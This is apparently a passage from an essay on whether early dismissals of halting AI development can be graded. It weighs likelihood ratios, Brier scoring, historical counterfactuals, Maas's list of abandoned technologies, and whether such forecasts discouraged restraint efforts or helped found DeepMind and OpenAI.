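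Relinquishing AI is a similar case. Success is almost certain if "trying" means that everyone capable of building AI sincerely tries not to, and failure is almost certain if it means that a charity with ten employees tries to stop everyone else. The first definition makes the dismissals false and the second makes them true, both for uninteresting reasons. It is more useful to ask whether an effort between these extremes could succeed, such as the American and Chinese governments both making a ban a leading aim of foreign policy and trying to get everyone else to comply. From here on, "a serious attempt" means an effort on roughly that scale.

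### Unwilling or unable

Southwood discusses an imaginary version of the swimmer Michael Phelps who has a severe phobia of jellyfish. Someone is drowning among harmless jellyfish, and Phelps would easily save the person if he tried, but his phobia makes him incapable of trying. Many people would say that the rescue is not feasible for him, although Brennan and Southwood's definition implies that it is.

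This gives a defender of the dismissals a good reply. Perhaps governments are like the frightened swimmer, and the fact that none has tried is a sign that they can't. Wiens describes how this could happen without a phobia. When the stakes are high and nobody can be sure others will cooperate, even well-meaning people may be too afraid to move first. He thinks this may explain why international economic cooperation broke down between the world wars. An American president who expects China to cheat might never begin serious talks, and a Chinese leader might hold back for the same reason.

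Stemplowska suggests that people are merely unwilling if some conceivable incentive would get them to try, and unable if none would. She thinks feasibility depends on difficulty, which she distinguishes from cost, following the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cycling a friend from Oxford to Heathrow is difficult but not costly, while kissing a frog is costly (because it is disgusting) but not difficult.

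Shutting down its own large AI projects is, like kissing the frog, something a government could do if it were willing. The difficult part is making sure everyone else has done the same. Governments will also accept enormous losses when frightened enough, as they did in 2020 when they closed schools, borders and much of their economies because of COVID-19. By Stemplowska's test, they are probably unwilling, rather than unable, to try to halt AI.

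Her test is generous, however, because it allows incentives that nobody could offer, such as immortality. A government counts as able to try even if it would act only after an AI had killed a million people, too late to prevent those deaths. The lack of any serious attempt since 2001 is therefore real evidence about how willing governments are, at least in a period when few people thought AI dangerous, but much weaker evidence about how an attempt would turn out.

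### What the absence of a halt is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much weaker the evidence is. Suppose an optimist thinks a serious attempt to halt AI would succeed with a probability of 0.3, and a pessimist thinks the probability is 0.02. Both put the probability of anyone making such an attempt in the period at 0.1, leaving aside whether the dismissals themselves discouraged people from trying.

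The optimist then gives a halt a probability of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and the pessimist gives it 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, so their probabilities of no halt are 0.97 and 0.998. Dividing the second of these by the first gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.03 in the pessimist's favour. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one view over another, and a ratio of 1 would mean no evidence either way. The table compares this with the results of an actual attempt, for a reader who began by thinking the two views equally likely.

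| Observation | Probability if the optimist is right | Probability if the pessimist is right | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 0.97 | 0.998 | 1.03 for the pessimist | 51% pessimist |
| A serious attempt fails | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.4 for the pessimist | 58% pessimist |
| A serious attempt succeeds | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 for the optimist | 94% optimist |

Even a ratio of 1.03 is too high for the real case, because the excess over 1 comes entirely from the possibility that somebody made a serious attempt and failed. If we know that nobody made one, the ratio is exactly 1, since both sides gave a probability of 0.9 to there being no attempt.

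A failed attempt is weak evidence because even the optimist gave it a 70% chance of failing. The failure would hardly do more to support someone who thought success impossible, since the likelihood ratio would be 1/0.7, or 1.43. A success is strong evidence because the pessimist thought it would almost never happen. Balancing one success would take about eight failures if the attempts were independent, which they probably wouldn't be.

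This asymmetry does not favour optimists overall. If the pessimist is right, 98 attempts in 100 will give weak evidence for pessimism, and the other two will give strong but misleading evidence for optimism.

A grader would have to look at how a halt to AI came about before treating it as a refutation of the dismissals. Southwood and Wiens argue in *“Actual” Does Not Imply “Feasible”* that people sometimes achieve things by a fluke, and that a fluke was not feasible beforehand. They are replying to campaigners who point out that abolishing the slave trade once looked infeasible and then happened. If the great powers agreed to halt AI only because a freak solar storm had just wrecked most of their data centres, their success would resemble an amateur surgeon's lucky operation.

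The same calculation applies to the movement for a halt that has grown since 2023. Suppose the movement has raised the chance of a serious attempt from 0.1 to 0.4, and that the optimist and the pessimist had thought it equally likely to appear. The probability of a halt rises fourfold for both, to 0.12 for the optimist and 0.008 for the pessimist, but neither has reason to change their estimate of what would happen if governments tried. The movement also makes future events more informative. If there is still no halt, the ratio in the pessimist's favour will be 0.992/0.88, or about 1.13.

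The movement is probably also some evidence about whether relinquishment could succeed, since politicians who already fear AI may negotiate harder and accept more inspections. Anyone whose pessimism came from believing that the public would never take the danger seriously should have become less pessimistic after 2023. But even a long petition has little bearing on Yudkowsky's claims about unanimity and cheap hardware.

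### Scoring a single forecast

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f².

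Suppose the true chance of a halt by some date is 0.1. One forecaster says 0.01 and another says 0.2. They are about equally far from the truth, with expected scores of 0.098 and 0.100. But if no halt happens, the first scores 0.0001 and the second scores 0.04, which is 400 times worse. A forecaster who gave exactly the right probability scores 0.01 and also looks much worse than the first.

On a single question like this, the overconfident forecaster scores better than the accurate one nine times out of ten. Over 100 independent questions of the same kind, the accurate forecaster would score better about 94% of the time. Nobody can ask 100 independent questions about whether humanity will halt AI, so the best score would mostly go to whoever made the most extreme forecast on the side that happened to win.

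Another drawback of the Brier score is that it can't be applied to a conditional forecast whose condition isn't met. If a tournament asked whether a serious attempt by the United States and China to halt AI would succeed, and they made no such attempt, the organisers would cancel the question. So the dismissals can't yet be scored as judgments about feasibility.

### Imagining the attempt

In 1996 Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin published six criteria for reasoning about how history might have gone differently. The writer should state clearly what changes and what is supposed to follow. The assumptions should be consistent with one another and alter as little of real history as possible. The account should fit well-established theories and known statistical patterns, and it should imply something else that people can check.

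Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, built on this work. He recommended predicting only a short way ahead, asking whether people would react in ways that pushed events back to their original course, and testing each imagined history against its rivals. He warned that without such rules, writers tend to produce "counterfactuals of convenience" that support what they already believe.

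The question "What if the great powers had seriously tried to halt AI in 2001?" does badly by these criteria. No major government was afraid of AI in 2001, so the writer has to give them a reason to be, such as a far more capable AI than anyone then had. That would require better computers or algorithms, and the imagined world soon has little in common with the real one. Levy distinguishes plausible changes from what scholars call miracle counterfactuals, in which the writer doesn't have to explain how the imagined world could have come about. These can help explore the logic of a theory, but they are a poor guide to what governments could have done.

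In a smaller counterfactual, the heads of the three leading American laboratories agree to the six-month pause in March 2023. A pessimist would predict that investors and impatient staff would force them to resume early, or that a rival would take the lead. An optimist would expect governments to use the time to set up a regulator. The prediction about a rival can be checked. No rival clearly matched GPT-4 until about the end of that year, so the leaders probably would not have lost much of their lead by pausing for six months. But this conclusion is about six months, and Yudkowsky's claim was about a ban without end. Counterfactual reasoning is most reliable over short periods, which the dismissals address least.

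Longer counterfactual stories need more assumptions. For example, whether the United States and China could have agreed on an AI treaty in the 2010s depends partly on whether their relations had to get worse. That question is itself a counterfactual, and *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* (Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock, 2021) is an article about it.

### Partial attempts and smaller predictions

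Real but partial attempts at restraint can be judged with less guesswork. One example is the American controls on AI chip exports to China, though they were meant to hold back one country rather than to halt AI. An optimist about restraint can point to China's small share of the world's AI computing power, and a pessimist can point to chip smuggling and to how closely Chinese models follow American ones. Both can claim to have expected this outcome because neither wrote down in advance how much smuggling or delay they expected.

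The optimist and the pessimist could make predictions about the next attempt. Britain wants the G20 countries to agree on an AI oversight compact in 2027. Suppose the optimist gives a probability of 0.2 that the United States and China will both accept some form of international inspection of AI projects by the end of 2028, and the pessimist gives 0.05. If both countries accept, the result favors the optimist by a likelihood ratio of 4; otherwise, it favors the pessimist by about 1.2. Either result would be more informative than another two years without a halt. Evidence from several such predictions could add up, although a single change of government might decide them all at once. The predictions also have to concern steps that matter for a halt, because governments might happily accept inspections that do not limit anything they want to do.

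A grader could also test people's understanding of politics on old events. Varnum, Hutcherson and colleagues note in *Predicting the Past* (2025) that historians routinely rely on their own expert judgment but have seldom considered making explicit predictions about the past and testing them. The grader could describe fifty little-known arms-control negotiations and ask people to predict the results without looking them up. If those who share Yudkowsky's view of human disunity predicted more accurately than those who don't, that would be some evidence for the coordination claim. The test would also give the grader fifty results instead of one. None of the negotiations would be about AI, so people could still argue about whether AI is different.

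### Maas's catalogue of restraint

The same doubt applies to reference classes, which are groups of similar past cases used to make a first estimate for a new one. The researcher Matthijs Maas has compiled a long list of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, and his essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives examples. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons known as "death dust". A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. Countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered.

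Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because the weapons that exist are much better known than the ones nobody built. When people do learn of a case of restraint, they tend to assume that the developers stopped because they realised the technology would never work. Maas found that in some cases treaty commitments, public pressure or worries about risk had made a real difference. He concluded that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than many people expected at the time.

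One objection is that cost or technical limits explain many of the cases. Maas lists cost among the reasons for abandoning nuclear-powered aircraft. He also includes the flying shuttle, a weaving device that appeared only in 1733, after five thousand years of weaving, but people who never think of an invention are not restraining themselves. Maas attributes the electric car's decline in the early twentieth century to drivers' taste for touring and their belief that petrol cars were more masculine, though the poor batteries of the day seem a simpler explanation. A defender could answer that the causes are hard to separate, since manufacturers might have improved batteries sooner if customers had cared more about exhaust fumes. Even so, nobody was trying to stop electric cars because they were dangerous.

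In online comments, Maas put his list at "about 160 candidate cases", said that many needed much further analysis, and described his ratings of their relevance to advanced AI as subjective. AI Impacts has its own list, limited to technologies that people had an incentive to pursue, which deals with part of the objection. But it includes plausible cases that the group has not investigated, among them fracking, human genetic engineering and airships, and aeroplanes may simply have outcompeted airships.

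A more basic problem is that a list of successful restraint leaves out the failures, and better research on each case would not fix that. The success rate would be 80% if the 160 cases came from 200 attempts, but 1% if they came from 16,000. Nobody has counted the attempts, and it would be hard to decide what counts as one.

The nuclear programmes are more useful because Maas gives a total. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so roughly 70% of the programmes never produced one. Yudkowsky, however, thought everyone would have to hold back. If each capable party independently had a 70% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them did would be 34% with three parties, under 3% with ten, and about four in a million with 35.

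The first two figures happen to be close to the optimist's 0.3 and the pessimist's 0.02 in the earlier example. Two people could therefore agree about how often countries show restraint and still disagree by a factor of twelve about a ban on AI, because they expect different numbers of countries and companies to be able to build it. The assumption of independence is crude because countries copy and threaten one another. An agreement among the strongest might make the rest much more likely to comply, and one defection might start a race.

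Maas pointed out that past restraint was easier when a technology needed long and uncertain development with no profitable products along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thought these conditions were weaker or absent for AI, and he didn't claim that his list made a halt likely. The list is a good reason to doubt claims that a halt is impossible, but we can't use it to estimate how likely one is.

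### Whether technology could have taken another path

Some people would give such cases little weight because they think the path of technology is more or less fixed. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day. If one inventor had given up, another would have produced much the same thing soon after, and determinists expect the same of AI.

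Their opponents point to inventions whose effects depended on where they appeared. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it had less effect there, partly because Chinese uses thousands of characters. They also point to moments when one person may have changed history. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of five incoming American missiles to be a false alarm, which may have prevented a nuclear war.

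Neither set of examples settles whether people could relinquish AI. Simultaneous discoveries show that a technology does not depend on one inventor, which is a good reason to doubt that a single company could stop AI by withdrawing. But nobody was trying to prevent Hall and Héroult from smelting aluminium, so we can't infer anything from their success about what an enforced ban would have done. Petrov's decision shows that an accident can change history, but as Southwood and Wiens would say, a lucky escape may have been a fluke. Technological history could be full of accidents and still be very hard for governments to control.

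Nuclear power is a more relevant example, because people deliberately opposed it. Strict regulation and fear of accidents held it back in several rich countries, although the reactors worked and the electricity was valuable. France and China still built many reactors, so nuclear power, like nuclear weapons, spread more slowly but did not stop.

In a later essay, *No True Scotland*, Maas discusses how people decide which parts of history count. He mentions "reference class tennis", in which people argue over whether AI is like electricity, social media or nuclear weapons. A determinist may also dismiss premodern examples as not coming from truly technological civilisations. Maas quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who thought technical change looked more haphazard before capitalism because no "economic force field" guided it. Maas replies that the break between premodern and modern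 societies is less sharp than this implies, and that nobody has found a good rule for excluding the earlier ones. He would admit a wide range of cases and then argue about how much weight each deserves.

This is a sensible rule, but for AI relinquishment Heilbroner's point should count for a lot at the weighing stage. Maas's list includes the Tokugawa shoguns' 250-year ban on firearms in Japan. The shoguns ruled a country largely closed to foreigners and faced no serious foreign invasion for most of that time. The ban shows that a determined government can keep a useful weapon from its subjects for that long, but it provides little evidence about whether rival powers, each afraid of falling behind, could hold back together.

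### Whether anyone can grade such judgments

Because we have only one history and such imperfect substitutes for a second, a sceptic may conclude that nobody can grade the dismissals. The philosopher Juha Räikkä, quoted by Southwood and Wiens, wrote that we "can never know what really was feasible in history", except that whatever happened must have been feasible. Levy cites the historian E. H. Carr, who regarded counterfactuals as parlour games, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that nobody can test one directly.

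Goodman was right about direct tests, but people often have good indirect evidence. Engineers can say that a bridge would collapse under a load it has never carried, because they have tested the same steel elsewhere. Political scientists have nothing as dependable as the strength of steel, so their estimates should be much less precise.

The sceptic would also have to give up much of ordinary history. As Levy argues, nearly every causal claim implies a counterfactual. Someone who says that competition prevented a pause in 2023 implies that a pause would have been more likely without it. If counterfactuals are meaningless, so is the most common explanation of why relinquishment is infeasible.

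The sceptic is right that nobody can grade the dismissals exactly. A fair reader could give a serious attempt to halt AI, begun in the 2000s, a 1% chance of success or a 30% chance, and nothing that has happened since should move them far towards either figure. But if nobody can know what was feasible, Yudkowsky and More could not have known either, so there was less reason in 2001 to call a halt impossible.

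## Judgments that help bring about their own outcome

Saying that AI can't be halted can also make a halt less likely, because people who believe it have no reason to try. If they don't try and nobody halts AI, the forecast will look correct partly because it discouraged them, which is no credit to the reasoning behind it.

### How a forecast can make itself true

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it come true. Predictions of when Halley's comet will return, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. Merton imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a false rumour that it is insolvent. Those who believe the rumour withdraw their money, and the growing queue persuades others to do the same. The bank cannot pay everyone on the same day, so it fails. Another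 of his examples is two nations that think war between them is inevitable and stockpile weapons in response to each other until they fight.

Merton also mentioned the opposite, which he called a suicidal prophecy and most people now call a self-defeating prophecy. If a warning that AI will kill everyone frightened governments into banning AI, the warning would prevent the disaster it predicted, and a careless grader would later count it as a false alarm.

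In his 1963 paper *Reflexive Predictions*, the philosopher Roger Buck tried to define when a prediction affects its own outcome. His main test was whether the prediction would still have come true if more or fewer people had heard it. People must also have believed it and acted on it.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, added that the people involved must misunderstand what happened. Suppose a teacher wrongly believes that a pupil is gifted and so teaches the pupil better. The pupil does well, and both of them conclude that the talent was there all along. Researchers can distinguish this from spotting real talent by telling teachers that randomly chosen pupils are promising. Nobody can run such an experiment on the history of AI, so a grader has to work out what would have happened if people had believed something else.

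The forecast that humanity would not relinquish AI could have come true by discouraging people from trying. The judgment that a serious attempt would fail could not have come true that way, because an attempt that nobody makes neither succeeds nor fails. But it could have made a later attempt more likely to fail by discouraging preparation. If a few researchers had been working on inspection methods since 2001, governments in 2023 would have had a better chance of enforcing a halt.

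Some invented numbers help separate these effects. Suppose a serious attempt at a halt had a 30% chance of success, and the dismissals halved the chance of anyone making one, from 20% to 10%. The dismissals then cut the chance of a halt from 6% to 3%, and raised the chance that a forecast of no halt would come true from 94% to 97%. The forecast's influence therefore accounts for very little of its success. But if AI without restraint is likely to kill everyone, lowering the chance of a halt by even three percentage points is a terrible harm.

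If an attempt had only a 2% chance of success, the dismissals lowered the chance of a halt from 0.4% to 0.2%. So the more accurate they were about feasibility, the less harm they did by discouraging attempts that would probably have failed anyway.

For the dismissals to have had this effect, people must have read or heard them and turned their time or money away from restraint as a result. Those people must also have been able to make a difference.

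### Whether anyone heeded the dismissals

Few people probably read Yudkowsky's two pages from 2001, but his audience was well connected. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, who had both made fortunes in technology, as key funders of the early field. With so few donors, changing one person's mind could have redirected much of the money. Hagey (2025) writes in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky profoundly influenced Thiel's early AI investments.

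This shows that powerful people listened to Yudkowsky about AI, but not that they knew or cared what he thought about relinquishment. Others, such as Hughes, had their own reasons for thinking a ban unworkable. By Buck's test, the dismissals had no effect on a reader who would have thought restraint hopeless anyway.

Wei Dai thinks that MIRI's plan was bad even on the evidence of its time, and that it discouraged other approaches. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he argues that the plan made it "very difficult" for people calling for a pause to attract attention and resources. One commenter found this plausible but asked for examples. The post names no pause advocate who lost an audience or a grant because of MIRI. This is only weak evidence against Dai, since people who never start a campaign leave few records, but without examples his claim is still mostly conjecture.

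The closest case in the discussion concerns a different alternative to MIRI's plan, enhancing human intelligence before anyone builds advanced AI. Dai recalled that another writer's effort to promote this seemed to be gaining support and then faded. He would be surprised if Yudkowsky's optimism about building Friendly AI hadn't contributed to the decline, but he admitted he had no direct evidence. Another participant offered a different explanation. When this person suggested funding such work, people replied that MIRI was surely doing it already. An organisation can crowd out an idea this way without opposing it, but that can't explain why there was no campaign for a halt, because nobody thought MIRI was running one.

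The timing is more informative. Hardly anyone in the field argued publicly for slowing AI down before 2022, the year of Grace's essay. In the 2000s this could have been because most people shared Yudkowsky's assumptions that AI would need little computing power and arrive in a sudden jump. Those assumptions make a pause look hopeless whether or not anyone has written a dismissal. But in the 2010s the field attracted many researchers who expected gradual progress, and they didn't campaign for a pause either. They may have inherited the habit of ignoring restraint as an option from the field's founders. They may also have wanted to stay on good terms with AI companies, or thought it too early to approach governments.

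The essayist Brian Tomasik was a partial exception. In *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, he argued in 2013 that governments might well be the first to build general AI and that hostility between them would make them take more risks. He concluded that donors should consider whether a charity improves international cooperation. But he was reluctant to publicise the danger of an arms race too openly, in case this sped the race up. This fear of a self-fulfilling prophecy gave him a reason to say less about restraint.

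The dismissals probably helped make restraint an unfashionable subject among people who worried about AI. The evidence is circumstantial, and it is stronger for the 2010s than for the 2000s, when the dismissals appeared.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

Dai also charges that MIRI's plan inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race to build AI. If so, Yudkowsky and his colleagues discouraged restraint and also helped create the companies that a halt would now have to restrain.

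The personal connections are well documented. Dai cites an article reporting that Shane Legg, who later cofounded DeepMind, first came across the idea of general AI in a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky. According to Richard Ngo's *What just happened* (2026), a critical history of AI alignment, Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his cofounder Demis Hassabis to Thiel at an event that MIRI helped to host. Ngo cites a book by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Thiel and concluded that the endorsement "meant a lot" because Yudkowsky had never recommended a company to Thiel before. Mallaby adds that Luke Nosek, rather than Thiel, drove the first investment in DeepMind by Thiel's firm, Founders Fund. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, credited Yudkowsky with being "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

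A commenter on Dai's post objected that Dai had conflated planning to build a Friendly AI with raising awareness of advanced AI, which were separate decisions. MIRI could have worked on its own AI without giving talks or introducing people to investors, and Yudkowsky could have done both without planning to build one. The commenter doubted that Hassabis founded DeepMind to beat MIRI, and thought it more likely that he expected MIRI to fail and saw it as a safety group with no bearing on his own technical work. The commenter conceded that raising awareness had probably brought advanced AI closer, but said it had also helped create the field of alignment. In 2004 Dai had urged the institute to publicise the dangers of unsafe AI, which would also have drawn attention to AI.

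This is a good objection, and it applies even more strongly to the dismissals. Someone can warn the public about AI while arguing for a ban, for a Friendly AI project or for neither. The talk in 2000 came before Yudkowsky had published his case against relinquishment or thought AI was dangerous. The introduction to Thiel is harder to separate from the dismissals, because someone who believed humanity could refrain from building AI would have had an obvious reason not to help a new AI company raise money. But Dai looked for an account of Yudkowsky's motives and found none.

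The belief that AI is inevitable may have mattered more than any particular text. When Altman first proposed OpenAI to Elon Musk, he wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google had better do it first. Ngo calls this "jumping down the slippery slope", where people think an outcome is so certain that their own contribution hardly matters, and then become one of the main forces behind it. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a camp whose members blame capitalism, weak regulation or China for making superintelligence inevitable, and conclude that their own company or country should build it first.

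Altman's email resembles Yudkowsky's 2001 argument, but he may have reached the idea independently. It is also unclear whether believing a halt to be impossible caused him to act as he did. Biggs raised this problem about one of Merton's examples, in which white Americans gave black children inferior schools because they believed them to be less intelligent. Biggs suspected that the belief mostly served to excuse hatred and fear, and asked whether white people would have paid for equal schools if that belief alone had changed. A grader can similarly ask whether Altman would have campaigned for a halt if he had thought one possible. A commenter on Ngo's history thought he would not have, and believed he wrote the email because he had noticed an opportunity to gain power. If that is right, OpenAI would probably have existed even if nobody had dismissed relinquishment.

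### Whether more campaigners could have mattered

Small movements have sometimes slowed powerful industries. *Go Mobilize*, a study of protests against genetically modified crops, credits the protests with a de facto European moratorium in the late 1990s. The protesters faced companies that probably spent more on lobbying than AI companies did when the study appeared. But the moratorium covered only Europe, and farmers elsewhere kept planting the crops. European shoppers could also refuse to buy the food, whereas in 2001 the public had no advanced AI to boycott.

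The open letter of March 2023 is a more recent example. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported six months later that the organisers had failed to get a pause but had made it more normal to express deep fears about AI. Evidently, words can quickly change what people feel able to say. However, the letter came out a few months after ChatGPT launched, when the public had a reason to pay attention. The same letter would probably have received little coverage in 2003.

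Merton tested one of his examples by looking at places where people had abandoned the false belief. White trade unionists had kept black workers out of their unions because they considered black workers strikebreakers, which left those workers with little choice but to take strikers' jobs. In industries where unions later admitted black workers, black strikebreakers virtually disappeared. The nearest equivalent for AI is MIRI's change of course in 2023. Since then many more people have supported a halt, but governments have not agreed to one. We can learn little from this, because MIRI changed course just as AI was becoming famous, and three years is a short time to agree on a treaty.

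The strongest evidence against the dismissals having had a large effect is that the field was small in the 2000s, as the Singularity Institute's accounts show, and its opinions mattered little to anyone with power. Companies wanted better products, and Tomasik thought that the armed forces of powerful countries would be naive to leave AI research in private hands indefinitely. Both had reasons to pursue AI whether or not philosophers called relinquishment impossible. Even if every dismissal of that decade had instead endorsed relinquishment, the most likely result by 2010 would have been a few more conferences and a small charity with an unpopular cause.

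By the 2010s, though, the field had rich donors and the attention of people who were founding AI companies. A few million dollars for research on verification, or a dozen people who understood both chips and treaties, might have given governments something to use in 2023. This probably would not have produced a halt by now, but it could have made one somewhat easier to arrange.

### Grading accuracy, reasoning and responsibility separately

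A grader who wants to account for the dismissals' influence on the outcome should grade their accuracy, reasoning and responsibility separately. Accuracy depends on whether the forecast came true, and the quality of the reasoning depends on what the writer could have known. Responsibility depends on what the forecast caused and whether the writer should have expected those effects.

Suppose a council plans to close a town's only hospital. A popular newspaper columnist writes that no campaign can save it, because the council has never reversed a decision. It has reversed two, and the newspaper's own archive has reports of both. A nurse who has booked a hall for a protest meeting cancels it after reading the column, and the hospital closes. It later emerges that the council had already signed a binding contract to sell the building, so the protest could not have saved the hospital. The columnist's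 forecast was accurate and the reasoning was poor, but the column did not cause the closure.

If the council had still been undecided, and a full hall would have persuaded it to keep the hospital, the grades for accuracy and reasoning would stay the same, but the columnist would bear much of the responsibility for losing the hospital. The column was equally careless in both cases, and that carelessness deserves criticism even if it did no harm.

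Responsibility is hard to assess when many people contribute to the same result. More, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and others all said that relinquishment could not work, so each could claim that the rest would have discouraged people without his help. Ngo rejects this kind of excuse, arguing that if two groups are both doing something harmful, each is responsible for taking part even if the harm would have happened without it. He also warns that people underestimate their own share. For example, Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was 3% of the billion dollars that donors had pledged. But OpenAI reportedly received only $133 million in donations, so the grant was more than a fifth of the total.

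Forecasters deserve blame for discouraging people if their claim went beyond the evidence and they had reason to expect that people would act on it. Discouraging someone is not enough by itself to deserve blame, because honest warnings that a plan is hopeless often save people from wasting years on it.

Yudkowsky's use of "impossible" went beyond the evidence from the start. In 2001 he had little reason to expect anyone with power to act on it. By the 2010s his listeners included rich donors and company founders, which gave him a much stronger reason to say publicly how unsure he ought to have been.
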